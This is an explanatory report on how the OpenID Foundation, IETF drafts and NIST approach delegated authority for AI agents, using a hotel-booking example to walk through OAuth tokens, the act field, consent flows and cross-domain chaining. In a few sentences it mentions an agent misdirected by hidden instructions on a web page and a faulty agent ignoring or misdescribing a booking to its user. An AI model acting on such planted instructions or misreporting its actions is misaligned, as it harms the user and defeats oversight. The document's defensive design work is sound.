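# How standards bodies want AI agents to carry delegated authority: the OpenID Foundation, the IETF and the agent protocols

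## Impersonation, delegation and the OpenID Foundation's 2025 whitepaper

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out in other systems, such as reading a calendar, querying a company's database or paying for a hotel room. Those systems have to establish who is making a request (authentication) and what that party may do (authorization). Both questions get harder when an agent works for someone, because each request then involves both the person who wanted something done and the program doing it.

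An AI agent impersonates a user when it acts with the user's own credentials and so appears to services as the user. With delegation, the agent acts under a grant that identifies both the user and the agent, and that the user can limit and withdraw. Several standards bodies are trying to make delegation work for agents. The main ones are the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains the login standard OpenID Connect, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's core protocols. Two newer specifications, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for connecting agents to tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) for connecting agents to one another, have their own authentication rules.

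### The same booking in two logs

Suppose that Ana asks an agent to book her a hotel room for at most €200 a night. The agent books one at €340. Ana complains, and the hotel opens its log. If Ana had given the agent her password, or had let it work inside her logged-in browser, the entry would look something like this:

```
12:02  user=ana  action=create_booking  price=340
```

As far as the hotel can tell, Ana booked the room. Its entry is the same whether she changed her mind about the price, the agent misunderstood her, or a web page with hidden instructions misdirected it. The password also gives access to the rest of her account, so the agent could have cancelled her other stays or spent her loyalty points. To shut the agent out, she has to change her own password.

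Under delegation the hotel can record more:

```
12:02  user=ana  actor=travel-agent-7  grant=5512  action=create_booking  price=340
```

Now the hotel knows that an agent made the booking, which agent it was and which permission it used. Ana can cancel grant 5512 without changing her password. The log still doesn't record why the agent made that choice, and delegation alone would not have stopped the booking. The grant would also have had to include the €200 limit, and the hotel would have had to check it.

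### OAuth, access tokens and the act field

Such grants usually use OAuth, an IETF framework that lets a user give software access to a service without sharing a password. OAuth has four roles. Ana is the resource owner. The application that wants access, here the agent, is the client. The authorization server, which in this example belongs to the hotel chain, obtains Ana's consent and issues credentials. The booking service is the resource server, which decides whether to accept each request and performs the action.

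The agent first sends Ana's browser to the authorization server with a list of the permissions it wants. Ana logs in on the hotel's own page, so the agent never sees her password, and she approves or refuses. If she approves, the server sends back a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token. The agent attaches this token to its requests. The token contains scopes, which are labels for kinds of permitted access, such as creating bookings or reading a profile. The booking service checks that a server it trusts issued the token, that the token has not expired and that its scopes cover the request.

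Many authorization servers write the token as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short list of fields with a digital signature. For Ana's booking the fields might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.hotel.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.hotel.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-7" },
  "scope": "bookings:create",
  "exp": 1796126700
}
```

The hotel's login server issued this token (iss) for use at the booking service (aud). The user is Ana (sub, for subject), and the party acting for her is travel-agent-7 (act, for actor). The token only allows creating bookings, and it expires at 12:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. Without the act line, the token would still be valid and narrowly scoped, but it would not show that an agent was involved.

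The act field comes from RFC 8693, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues published as *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020). Token exchange means trading one token for another, for example one with narrower rights. Under the RFC, a server may issue a new token that names only the user (impersonation) or one that names both the user and the actor (delegation). A company can therefore use OAuth throughout and still run agents whose tokens don't distinguish them from its employees.

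Ana's token doesn't include the €200 limit either, because a scope names a kind of access and has no natural place for an amount. A later OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client request permission in structured detail. Those details could include a price ceiling, but only if the hotel's systems support the extension.

The documents behind this machinery differ considerably in standing. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews it. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), an individual draft of this kind, points out that the act field exists but has no consistent profile across token types. Its header names the OAuth working group and gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, but both reflect only the author's hopes. If a chartered IETF working group adopts a draft, the group takes over the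 text and the file name starts with "draft-ietf", but the draft is not yet a standard. A standards-track RFC, such as RFC 8693, has also passed IETF-wide review and been approved by the IETF's steering group. The OpenID Foundation makes a similar distinction between its working groups, which write specifications, and its community groups, which discuss problems and use cases. In June 2026 its AuthZEN working group approved two drafts on authorization for agents (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The charter of its *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* explicitly leaves protocol development to working groups.

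### How the whitepaper came about

That community group compiled the whitepaper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which the Foundation released on 7 October 2025. The Foundation's board had commissioned it that April, concerned that AI developers and identity specialists were working separately and that AI platforms would repeat mistakes with known remedies. Tobin South was lead editor, and the title page lists twenty other people. Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative collaborated on the paper, and WorkOS, a company that sells login software to businesses, supported South's time on the project.

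The whitepaper is an analysis, not a standard that products can comply with. It reports no experiments or surveys, and its six failure cases are hypothetical, so they are only as convincing as its reasoning about existing protocols. Some contributors also had their own proposals among the solutions. Ayesha Dissanayaka co-wrote the IETF draft that the paper offers as a pattern for delegation, and Subramanya Nagabhushanaradhya wrote a cited proposal to extend OpenID Connect to agents. This is normal in standards work, where the people who know a gap best are often trying to fill it, but it is a reason to read the paper's solutions more cautiously than its account of the problems.

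### The cases that existing standards cover

South starts by observing that an agent calling an outside service is a client like any other, so two decades of practice with web and mobile applications apply to it. That practice covers agents well when they use several tools inside one trust domain (a set of systems that rely on the same authorization server) while the user is present. For example, an employee asks an assistant to look up a customer, update a project plan and search the internal knowledge base. The company's login system authenticates the employee, administrators decide which scopes the assistant can have, and all the tools accept tokens from the same source. For this case, the paper recommends OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of OAuth that was still an adopted draft when the paper cited it.

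OAuth also works for consumer agents, up to a point. A person who connects an assistant to an email account approves the access on an OAuth consent screen, and the paper treats this as the main way to grant delegated authority, provided that the scopes are clear. For companies, it adds SCIM, a standard for creating, changing and deleting user accounts across many applications at once. An administrator could manage agents the same way, recording an owner for each agent and formally removing it when it is no longer needed. At the time, the SCIM extension for agents was a draft by a single author.

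Even here, the paper notes, services often log an agent's call exactly as they log the user's own. When a token does identify the software, it usually does so by a client ID. That ID may cover a whole product, such as a travel app with a million users, and it does not identify the model, its version or the particular agent. The paper calls for credentials with separate identifiers for the human and the agent, and it names the act field as one way to provide them.

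### Where the whitepaper finds them failing

One difficulty is that OAuth tokens are often short-lived and tied to a user's session, which suits a person at a screen but not an agent whose task lasts much longer. The whitepaper's example is an agent that spends days or weeks bringing a new employee on board by ordering hardware, creating an HR record and enrolling the person in benefits. South concludes that such an agent needs a durable identity of its own, with authority that outlasts the session of whoever started it. For decisions beyond its remit, such as a signing bonus above the usual limit, it could use Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID specification in which the authorization server sends an approval request to a person's phone or other device while the agent continues with other work. Ana's agent could use CIBA to ask whether €230 would be acceptable.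 The drawback of a durable identity is that if an attacker takes it over, cancelling the current token is not enough, and the company has to delete the identity itself from every system that has a record of it.

A different problem arises when an agent works across organisations. The paper gives the example of a financial adviser agent that collects data from a user's bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single login system covers all three, so the investment platform has to judge whether a grant that began at the bank is genuine. Some systems for identifying software work well inside one company because the company controls the machines the software runs on. An outside firm cannot inspect those machines, so it has much less evidence to rely on. The paper's candidates for carrying a grant between organisations include two IETF drafts on cross-domain authorization.

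Agents also hand work to other agents. If Ana's travel agent passes the hotel search to a specialist agent, the specialist should get the right to search and perhaps to hold a room, but no access to her payment details. The whitepaper calls this passing on of authority "recursive delegation" and the narrowing of rights "scope attenuation". An authorization server can narrow the rights through token exchange, but each step requires a call to the server. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder reduce a token's rights without contacting anyone. That is faster, but a user who withdraws the first agent's access has no clear way to cancel the tokens further down the chain. South describes revocation in such chains as largely unsolved, and suggests giving each token a fixed number of uses to limit the damage if access is withdrawn late.

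An agent shared by several users is perhaps the hardest case, because OAuth assumes that one person grants access to one client. In the paper's scenario, a chief financial officer adds an agent to a company chat channel to answer questions. The agent can read salaries because the officer can, and it may reveal them in the channel when a colleague asks an innocent question. The officer would want the agent limited to the permissions that everyone in the channel shares. The whitepaper finds no popular protocol that supports this.

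The last problem is consent fatigue, the habit of approving requests unread when there are too many of them. For example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it earns the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of calls within seconds, pausing campaigns and changing bids. Asking the analyst to approve each call would be useless, because they would soon click "allow" by reflex. The paper proposes that people set limits in advance, such as a budget and a list of permitted targets. The service would enforce these limits, and only unusual requests would need human approval. The paper also suggests that users approve a plain-language statement of intent, which software would then translate into precise permissions.

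The translation step looks like the weak point of that proposal. South argues that fixed rules will contain the agent even if it misunderstands its instructions, which is true when the rules are right. But if a model writes the rules from the same ambiguous sentence, they can include the same misreading. The paper also acknowledges that permission given in advance to a flexible agent has to be fairly broad, which is in tension with the security principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets no more access than a task needs.

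The remedies in these scenarios were at very different stages when the whitepaper appeared.

| Problem | Remedy in the whitepaper | Standing in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that name only the user | On-behalf-of flow for AI agents | Individual Internet-Draft |
| Approval while the user is away | CIBA | Published OpenID specification |
| Several organisations | Identity chaining; identity assertion grant | Adopted IETF drafts |
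| Chains of agents | Token exchange | RFC 8693, a Proposed Standard |
| Narrowing a token offline | Macaroons, Biscuits | Token formats outside the IETF process |
| Several users at once | Finer-grained access control | No popular protocol |
| Consent fatigue | Limits set in advance | Design patterns |

### Replacing impersonation with delegated authority

The whitepaper firmly recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, mainly for accountability. When a service cannot separate the agent's actions from the user's, nobody can trace how an error happened, and a company cannot show an auditor who did what. A token that identifies both the user and the agent links them from the first request, and every later control builds on that link. A service must be able to recognise agents to apply stricter rules to them than to people, and it can block one agent without locking out its owner only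 if the two have separate identities.

The argument has limits, some of which South raises. One is privacy, because the identifiers that let an auditor follow an agent between services also let others profile the person behind it. The paper mentions cryptographic methods by which an agent could prove a single fact, such as that it may read medical data, without revealing who it is, but says they remain hard to fit into existing identity standards. Another limit concerns agents that operate a browser as a person would. If Ana's agent clicks through the hotel's website in her session, it never requests a token, so the hotel has no place to put an act field. The paper points to Web Bot Auth, an IETF proposal by which an agent signs its web requests. That would show the hotel which platform the visitor comes from, but not whether Ana had authorised the booking.

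The whitepaper closes with general recommendations. Developers should build on existing standards now, leave room for newer forms of delegation, and follow the enterprise security profiles that IPSIE, another OpenID group, is preparing. Companies should enter agents in their identity systems as they do employees, with an accountable owner and a verifiable removal process. Standards bodies should speed up work on the missing protocols before vendors fill the gap with incompatible products. Microsoft, Okta and others were already rolling out agent identity systems when the paper came out, and it describes the interoperability between such systems as limited. The accompanying announcement, the OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), also calls for urgency because proprietary designs would be far more costly to correct later.

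### The group's later work and NIST's view

In March 2026 the community group's threat modelling subgroup answered a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is blunter than the whitepaper. It ranks credential sharing between people and agents as the most pressing threat, above any new technical exploit, and its most important recommendation is that agents have their own identities. Members told the subgroup that AI assistants at some private equity firms log in to email and document systems as the firm's partners while examining takeover targets, and that agents at some insurers decide claims under human adjusters' accounts. The members' reports include no names or counts, so they show that the practice occurs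 in sensitive settings but not how common it is.

The response also explains that impersonation weakens defences unrelated to AI, such as rate limits and fraud detection, which rely on each credential belonging to one actor with steady habits. An agent working at machine speed under a person's account breaks that assumption and makes it harder to notice when a thief has taken over the account. The subgroup wants tokens for most agent operations to last only minutes; its members had seen production systems that stored tokens valid for four months.

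The response changes part of the diagnosis, arguing that many of the risks have little to do with token formats and come from weak ways of deciding whom to trust, such as manually compiled lists of approved partners and unsigned tool descriptions. Even a token with correct sub and act fields is of little use to a hotel that does not know the server that issued it. The subgroup therefore asks for a shared layer of signed information about issuers and their keys, and suggests the Foundation's OpenID Federation as one way to build it. Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services, who co-chairs the community group, has also worked on these questions at the IETF as a co-author of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), an individual draft that applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol.

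NIST had opened a second line of work in February 2026, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, proposed a project to demonstrate how identity standards apply to agents. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST drew on those comments in *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026 that agrees with most of the whitepaper's diagnosis. The post says that handing personal and company credentials to agents has quickly become common, and that agents need unique identifiers and credentials tied to the user or system that operates them. It also warns of consent fatigue, which it compares to attacks in which criminals flood someone with login prompts until the person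 approves one.

NIST, however, presents these as old identity problems that agents make worse and expects existing standards to do much to solve them, while the whitepaper says more about what those standards lack. NIST's post only briefly mentions narrowing authority along chains of agents and does not discuss agents that serve several users. NIST is also less confident about consumer use. A hotel or bank has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer, and NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one. The agreement between the two bodies is some evidence, but not independent confirmation, because both drew on much the same community of identity specialists.

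The August post diagnosed problems and promised a sequel on the principles that durable agent systems need. The sequel, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three colleagues, appeared on 27 October. NIST plans further publications from the project to help organisations adopt identity standards for agents.

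## Naming the agent when the user consents: the IETF on-behalf-of draft

RFC 8693 defines the act field but does not cover how a server asks Ana to approve a particular agent. In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) proposed adding the agent's name to OAuth's usual consent process. Both work for WSO2, which sells identity software. The OpenID Foundation's whitepaper offers their on-behalf-of flow as a pattern for delegation.

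### From the hotel's refusal to an access token

In plain OAuth, Ana's agent would be the client. The draft separates the client, the travel app on Ana's phone, from the actor, travel-agent-7, which works behind the app. The agent must already hold an actor token, a signed credential that identifies it to the hotel chain's authorization server. Senarath and Dissanayaka don't specify how the agent gets this token, though they note that the whole process relies heavily on it for security.

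The process usually starts with a refusal. The agent tells the app that it needs to act for Ana, and the app tries to make the booking with whatever token it has. If the token is missing or invalid, the booking service answers with error 401. If the token is valid but doesn't cover bookings, the service answers with error 403 and the scope that the app lacks:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
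  required_scope="bookings:create"
```

The app then sends Ana's browser to the hotel's login server with a request like this one (shortened):

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=travel-app
  &scope=bookings:create
  &code_challenge=...
  &requested_actor=travel-agent-7
```

Only the last line is new. The server has to recognise the agent in requested_actor, so an app cannot ask Ana to approve an agent unknown to the server. This is easy inside a company, which can keep a register of its own agents, but a hotel chain's server would need to recognise the agents of every travel company whose customers want to book.

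Next, Ana logs in and sees a consent screen, which might read "Travel App wants to let travel-agent-7 create bookings for you". The draft's overview treats this screen as a fixed step, but the detailed rules make it optional. Under those rules, the server MAY show a consent screen, and the screen SHOULD identify the app, the agent and the scopes, which in IETF documents is a recommendation. A server could therefore follow the rules without showing Ana the agent's name, which is a strange gap in a proposal about explicit consent. The name may not help her much anyway if it resembles the one in the draft's own example, actor-finance-v1.

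If Ana approves, the server sends the app a one-time code and records that the code belongs to Ana, this app and this agent. The app trades the code for an access token, and this time it includes the agent's credential:

```
POST /token
grant_type=authorization_code
  &client_id=travel-app
  &code=...
  &code_verifier=...
  &actor_token=...
```

The code verifier is a secret the app generated at the start. The app sent only a hash of it with the first request, as code_challenge, and now sends the secret. The server makes five checks before it issues a token.

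| The server checks that | This prevents |
|---|---|
| the code is recent and unused | anyone from redeeming an old code again |
| the code belongs to this app | one app from redeeming another app's code |
| the code verifier matches the earlier hash | a thief who intercepted the code from redeeming it |
| the actor token is valid and has not expired | a program from posing as the agent without its credential |
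| the actor token identifies the agent in requested_actor | a different agent from using Ana's approval |

The last check is the draft's main contribution. Suppose the travel company also runs a marketing agent. In plain OAuth, the app could redeem Ana's code and let the marketing agent use the resulting access token. Under the draft, the server would reject the request because the marketing agent's actor token doesn't identify the agent Ana approved.

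For Ana's booking, the main fields of the resulting token would be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.hotel.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.hotel.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "azp": "travel-app",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-7" },
  "scope": "bookings:create",
  "exp": 1796130120
}
```

The azp field (for authorized party) identifies the app, so the hotel can now record the user, the app and the agent separately. The token lasts an hour, as in the draft's example, whereas the OpenID subgroup wanted lifetimes of minutes.

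The matching check offers protection only when the access token is issued. The app, not the agent, sends the actor token and receives the access token, so the check shows that the app has the agent's credential but not that the agent made the request. The access token in the draft's example is also a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. Flanagan (2026) compares such tokens to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. If the app later gave the token to the marketing agent, the hotel's log would still name travel-agent-7. One remedy is to tie each token to a cryptographic key and make the software prove that it holds the key. OAuth already has a published method for this, DPoP, and the OAuth working group discussed another in September 2026, but the on-behalf-of draft requires neither.

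### Two versions and an expiry date

Senarath (2025) published the first version, *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, alone in May. It called the new parameters requested_agent and agent_token, and defined a new grant type, a new kind of token request that every authorization server would have had to support. By version 02, in August, the draft had gone back to OAuth's ordinary code exchange with one extra parameter, which is easier to add to existing software. It had also replaced "agent" with RFC 8693's term "actor" and added the service's refusal as the opening step.

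Version 00 requires servers to be able to check whether a token has been revoked, and it lists the events that could trigger revocation: the user withdraws consent, or someone disables the user's account, the app, the agent or the agent's credential. Version 02 tells the service to check for revoked tokens but no longer includes this useful list.

The draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, remained an individual proposal. The OAuth working group did not adopt it, although its file name, which begins "draft-oauth", looks official. Its intended status was "Informational" rather than "Standards Track". It expired in late February 2026, and the IETF's entry for it lists no replacement. A company can still build the flow, but it cannot expect other companies' servers to support requested_actor.

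### Workload or principal

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the draft that Jeff Lombardo co-wrote with Kasselman and others, avoids the new parameters by treating the agent as the OAuth client. It classes the agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software such as a server process. Ana's token would have "ana" in the sub field and "travel-agent-7" in the client_id field. With only one agent involved, the token would need no act field.

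The workload view lets companies reuse their existing systems for identifying software. Kasselman and colleagues give each agent exactly one identifier in a format from WIMSE, an IETF working group on workload identity. A widely used version is the SPIFFE ID, an address such as spiffe://travel.example/agent/7. A provisioning system inspects the agent and the machine it runs on, then issues a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. When Ana approves a request, the agent itself redeems the code using this credential, so no app has to carry the code. The draft rejects fixed API keys for agents because anyone who copies such a key can use it and the key doesn't identify the caller.

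The six authors work at Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, which gives the draft more industry weight than the WSO2 proposal. Kasselman and colleagues issued version 03 in July 2026, and it is still an individual draft.

Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (2026), argues for treating agents as identity principals in their own right, alongside people. Kalyanasundaram objects to the workload view because a workload identity is better at identifying a service than at showing on whose behalf it acts and with what consent. The paper also recommends, as the whitepaper does, that every agent have an accountable owner, and adds that removing an agent should also remove any sub-agents and permissions that derive from it. Neither kind of token provides these things.

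The disagreement is smaller than the labels suggest. Kalyanasundaram wants to extend OAuth, OpenID Connect and SCIM rather than replace them, calls workload identity a natural foundation for agents, and cites the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as a way to add the missing information about delegation. The paper is an argument and reports no trial of its own. It comes from WSO2, the same company as the on-behalf-of draft. Its strongest point is that identifying an agent doesn't identify its owner. The hotel can read in Ana's token that travel-agent-7 made the booking, but not which person or company is responsible for travel-agent-7. A company can look up the owners of its own agents in its directory, but the hotel has no directory that covers a stranger's agent.

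### The software or one running copy

Both views depend on agreement about what an agent's identifier refers to. At IETF 127, held in San Francisco in November 2026, a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups touched on this question. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the discussion showed OAuth's users have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. The name travel-agent-7 could refer to a whole product, to version 7 of it, or to the copy working for Ana this afternoon.

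The choice affects what the hotel can do when something goes wrong. The hotel wants to block every copy of version 7 if that version misreads prices, but only Ana's copy if a malicious web page has misdirected it. A single identifier cannot serve both purposes well. The on-behalf-of draft calls for an identifier that is unique "within the system", but its sample name, actor-finance-v1, looks like a software version.

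Using a cryptographic key as the identifier doesn't fully solve the problem. At an OAuth meeting in September 2025, one participant said that a key tied to a client becomes an implicit client ID, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Another answered that many systems need a stable identifier but also need to change their keys regularly.

Giving each copy its own identifier also adds to the privacy problem that the whitepaper raises, because if a copy works only for Ana, its identifier in effect identifies her. Flanagan points out that an agent's requests can reveal more than browsing does, because they may include the person's goals and constraints. She also notes that a service can sometimes confirm that an agent has authority without learning who gave it.

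### What the user actually wanted

None of this would have stopped the €340 booking, because the scope still contains no price limit. Kasselman and colleagues call the task a user gives an agent its "mission", and they explicitly do not cover how to translate a mission into permissions.

Many agent products deal with this by asking "Shall I go ahead?" in their own window. The hotel never sees the answer, and a faulty agent could ignore it or describe the booking wrongly. Kasselman and colleagues do not count such a click as authorization unless the authorization server turns it into a grant. They suggest CIBA for this, but add that only the client can start a CIBA request, which fits poorly when approval is needed in the middle of a task.

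Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, let the service start the process instead. Three of the four authors also worked on the workload draft, and this proposal, from June 2026, is likewise an individual draft. For Ana's booking it would work as follows:

1. The agent asks for the €340 room with its existing token. A header in the request signals that it can handle a challenge.
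2. The booking service decides that this booking needs approval. It refuses the request and returns a signed description of the exact operation.
3. The agent passes the description to Ana's app without changing it.
4. The app checks the hotel's signature and sends the description to the authorization server. It may show the details to Ana first, so that she can stop there.
5. The server checks the description too, decides who has to approve, and asks that person. Meanwhile the app checks back every few seconds.
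6. If Ana approves, the server issues a token for this booking only. The token in the draft's example lasts two minutes.
7. The agent repeats its request with the new token, and the booking service compares the token with the booking before accepting it.

The signed description, which the authors call a challenge, might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://booking.hotel.example",
  "aud": "https://login.hotel.example",
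  "txn": "booking-88213",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "hotel_booking",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "price": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "340.00" }
  }],
  "reason": "This booking needs the guest's approval.",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-7" }
}
```

Because the hotel writes and signs the price, a misdirected agent cannot tell Ana that the room costs €200. The transaction number (txn) appears again in the new token, so the agent cannot use her approval for a different booking. The server may narrow the hotel's request but not broaden it. Someone other than the user can also be the approver. If an employee's agent requests access to a colleague's files, the server can ask the colleague to approve.

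The weakness is that the service decides when to ask. The hotel doesn't know about Ana's €200 limit, and it has little commercial reason to interrupt a €340 sale. The method suits cases where the service has its own reasons to check, as a bank would with the £5,000 payment in the draft's example. If services asked about every small step, consent fatigue would return.

### Tying authority to a mission

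McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, tries to record Ana's limit before the agent starts. The travel app sends the authorization server a structured description of the task, with a goal, the services involved, any constraints and an end date. The server works out which permissions the task needs, and Ana approves those permissions rather than the goal alone. For a one-night stay they might be:

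```
{
  "type": "mission_resource_access",
  "resource": "https://booking.hotel.example",
  "actions": ["bookings.create"],
  "constraints": {
    "max_amount": { "amount": "200.00", "currency": "EUR" }
  }
}
```

The server stores the approved task as a lasting record, called the mission, with hashes of the description and the permissions so that an auditor can later detect any change. Every token for the task includes the permissions and a reference to the mission. If Ana cancels the mission, the server issues no more tokens for it, although tokens already in use may keep working until they expire.

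The hotel could then refuse the €340 room if its system reads the limit. A service that supports missions must reject a request if it cannot enforce one of the constraints, but an older service that reads only scopes would still accept the booking. The limit also applies to each action separately, so an agent could book ten rooms at €199. The draft leaves total budgets to an experimental companion document. For agents whose actions have serious consequences, McGuinness wants a further layer that checks each action as it happens, which is also left to a separate specification.

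Translating Ana's words into permissions remains the difficult part. McGuinness prefers that the client propose exact permissions and that the server only trim them, because the same input and policy then give the same result. A server may also generate permissions from free text, perhaps with a language model, but the draft warns that this method is the least portable and may not give the same result twice. Either way, the draft does not cover how an app turns a spoken request into the structured description. If the app writes €2,000 instead of €200, Ana is protected only if she notices the error on the consent screen.

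*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) defines a new protocol instead of extending OAuth, whose main specification Hardt edited. In AAuth, every running copy of an agent has its own identifier and signing key, and it signs each request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Each person can choose a "person server" that represents them to services. The agent proposes a mission to that server, with a written description and a list of tools, and the server and the person approve it. The server then logs its dealings with the agent. When the agent asks for more access, the person or a system acting for them judges the request against the mission's purpose and what the agent has done so far.

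That judgement could catch problems that no fixed rule covers, such as a travel agent asking to read medical records. But it is less predictable than a price limit, and it depends partly on the agent's own explanation of why it needs access. Once the agent has a token, it calls the hotel directly, without going through the supervisor. AAuth is also unusual on privacy, because in three of its five ways of granting access, the service learns which person the agent works for but receives no identifier for the agent.

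McGuinness's blog post *Mission Architecture on AAuth* describes mission-bound authorization as the incremental path for companies that already use OAuth, and asks whether AAuth is the fresh start for the same idea. It objects that AAuth did not then clearly provide for lasting authority over a task. A later post, *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, withdraws that criticism because the published protocol had made missions a central concept. Mission-bound authorization and AAuth both remain individual drafts. Hardt was still revising AAuth in September 2026, when version 11 appeared.

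Ted Hardie raised a more basic point in July 2026, at an IETF session on agent communication where Hardt had brought up missions. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) paraphrase him as saying that a token showing that a request relates to a mission differs from a token that authorizes an action, and that designers should keep the two apart. Lombardo similarly described a mission as a record of the original request and the work that follows from it.

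The distinction matters to the hotel because a token that shows only that a booking belongs to Ana's trip lets it trace the booking and group it with related ones, but gives it no basis for deciding whether €340 is acceptable. McGuinness's tokens contain both kinds of information in separate fields, and the draft warns that a reference to a mission is not by itself mission-bound authorization. A hotel that accepted any request with a valid mission reference would repeat the original mistake, because it would know the agent's task without checking what Ana had allowed.

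## Passing authority along a chain of agents and organisations

So far, Ana's agent has called the hotel directly. Now suppose she has an account with a travel company whose authorization server obtained her consent. Her agent, travel-agent-7, hands the booking to a specialist agent at the same company, booking-agent-3, perhaps over A2A. The specialist finds a room at a hotel chain where Ana has never approved either agent. The hotel chain runs its own authorization server, so it is a separate trust domain. When booking-agent-3 calls the hotel chain, Ana may no longer be at her phone to approve the request.

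### Why the agent should not forward its token

The travel company's server gave travel-agent-7 a token with these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.travel.example",
  "aud": "https://trips.travel.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-7" },
  "scope": "trips:read hotels:book payments:use",
  "exp": 1796130000
}
```

If travel-agent-7 simply forwarded this token to the specialist, and the specialist presented it to the hotel, a correctly built hotel service would refuse it. The token's aud field names the travel company's trip service as the intended recipient, and the hotel has no dealings with the server that issued the token.

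Forwarding the token is also dangerous. If it's a bearer token, the specialist could use Ana's payment details, which it doesn't need, and so could anyone who reads the hotel's incoming requests. If the server tied the token to travel-agent-7's key instead, the specialist couldn't use it.

Token exchange deals with most of these problems within the travel company. travel-agent-7 asks the company's server for a second token, which names booking-agent-3 as the actor and covers only hotel bookings. But the hotel still has no reason to accept a token from the travel company's server.

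### Trading a grant for the hotel's own token

Parecki, Schwenkschuster and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine token exchange with RFC 7523, a 2015 standard that lets an authorization server accept a signed JWT as the basis for issuing an access token. For Ana's booking, the steps would be:

1. booking-agent-3 asks the travel company's authorization server to exchange its token for a grant addressed to the hotel chain's authorization server.
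2. The travel company's server decides whether to allow this. If it does, it returns a short-lived signed JWT, the authorization grant, which identifies Ana.
3. The agent presents the grant to the hotel's authorization server.
4. The hotel's server verifies the signature and the expiry time, and checks that the aud field names it. It works out which of its own accounts belongs to Ana and applies its own policy.
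5. If the grant passes, the hotel's server issues an access token for the booking service.
6. The agent makes the booking with that token.

The booking service doesn't need any information about the travel company, because it accepts tokens only from the hotel's own server. But the procedure cannot create the trust that step 4 relies on. The hotel's server must already have the travel company's public key, and the hotel must have some reason to believe the company's signed statements about Ana.

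This document is closer to a finished standard than the others on chains. The working group member who steered it through approval reported strong support and no controversial points, and listed implementations including those by Keycloak, Okta and Auth0. Several of these cover a narrower case, in which one company's login system serves both applications, so they are weaker evidence that chaining works between companies that don't share a login system. An operations reviewer rated the text "Not Ready" on 12 May 2026. The IETF's steering group had approved it by mid-June, subject to a revised version, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* document list. The draft reached version 17 in July.

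### When a company's login system brokers the access

Chaining deliberately leaves many details open, so two companies could both follow it and still find that their systems can't connect. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) specifies those details for applications that share an identity provider, the system that lets people log in to many applications with one account. This pattern is also called Cross-App Access.

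Suppose that Ana is travelling for work. Her employer's identity provider logs her in both to the travel app and to the hotel chain's corporate booking site. In plain OAuth, the app would connect to the booking site directly, and the identity provider would not see the connection. Under the draft, the app instead sends the provider the signed proof of login that it received when Ana signed in. The provider checks the employer's policy and returns a grant such as this:

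```
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "aud": "https://login.hotel.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "client_id": "travel-app-at-hotel",
  "scope": "bookings:create",
  "jti": "grant-90417",
  "iat": 1796126400,
  "exp": 1796126700
}
```

The client_id identifies the app to the hotel. It may differ from the employer's client_id for the app, because the app is registered separately with each. The hotel's server can find Ana's account using a stable identifier or her email address, and may create an account during the exchange if its policy allows. It also decides for itself which scopes to grant. An optional field can hold structured permissions, so the €200 limit could also reach the hotel's server if both sides support the field.

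The hotel's server never asks Ana to approve the access. That suits business travel, where the employer pays for the room and decides which applications its staff may connect, and it spares Ana another consent screen. But the agent's authority then depends more on her employer's policy than on her own choice. Parecki and colleagues also intend the pattern for consumer services, but it always requires an identity provider that the hotel already trusts for logins, and there may be none for a private holiday.

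### Passing context between the hotel's own services

The booking service may call separate services for room inventory, prices and payment. Forwarding the agent's access token to each would recreate the original problem on a smaller scale. The OAuth working group is therefore developing transaction tokens, which are short-lived signed JWTs for use inside one trust domain. A transaction token records who or what started a transaction, its purpose and its main parameters.

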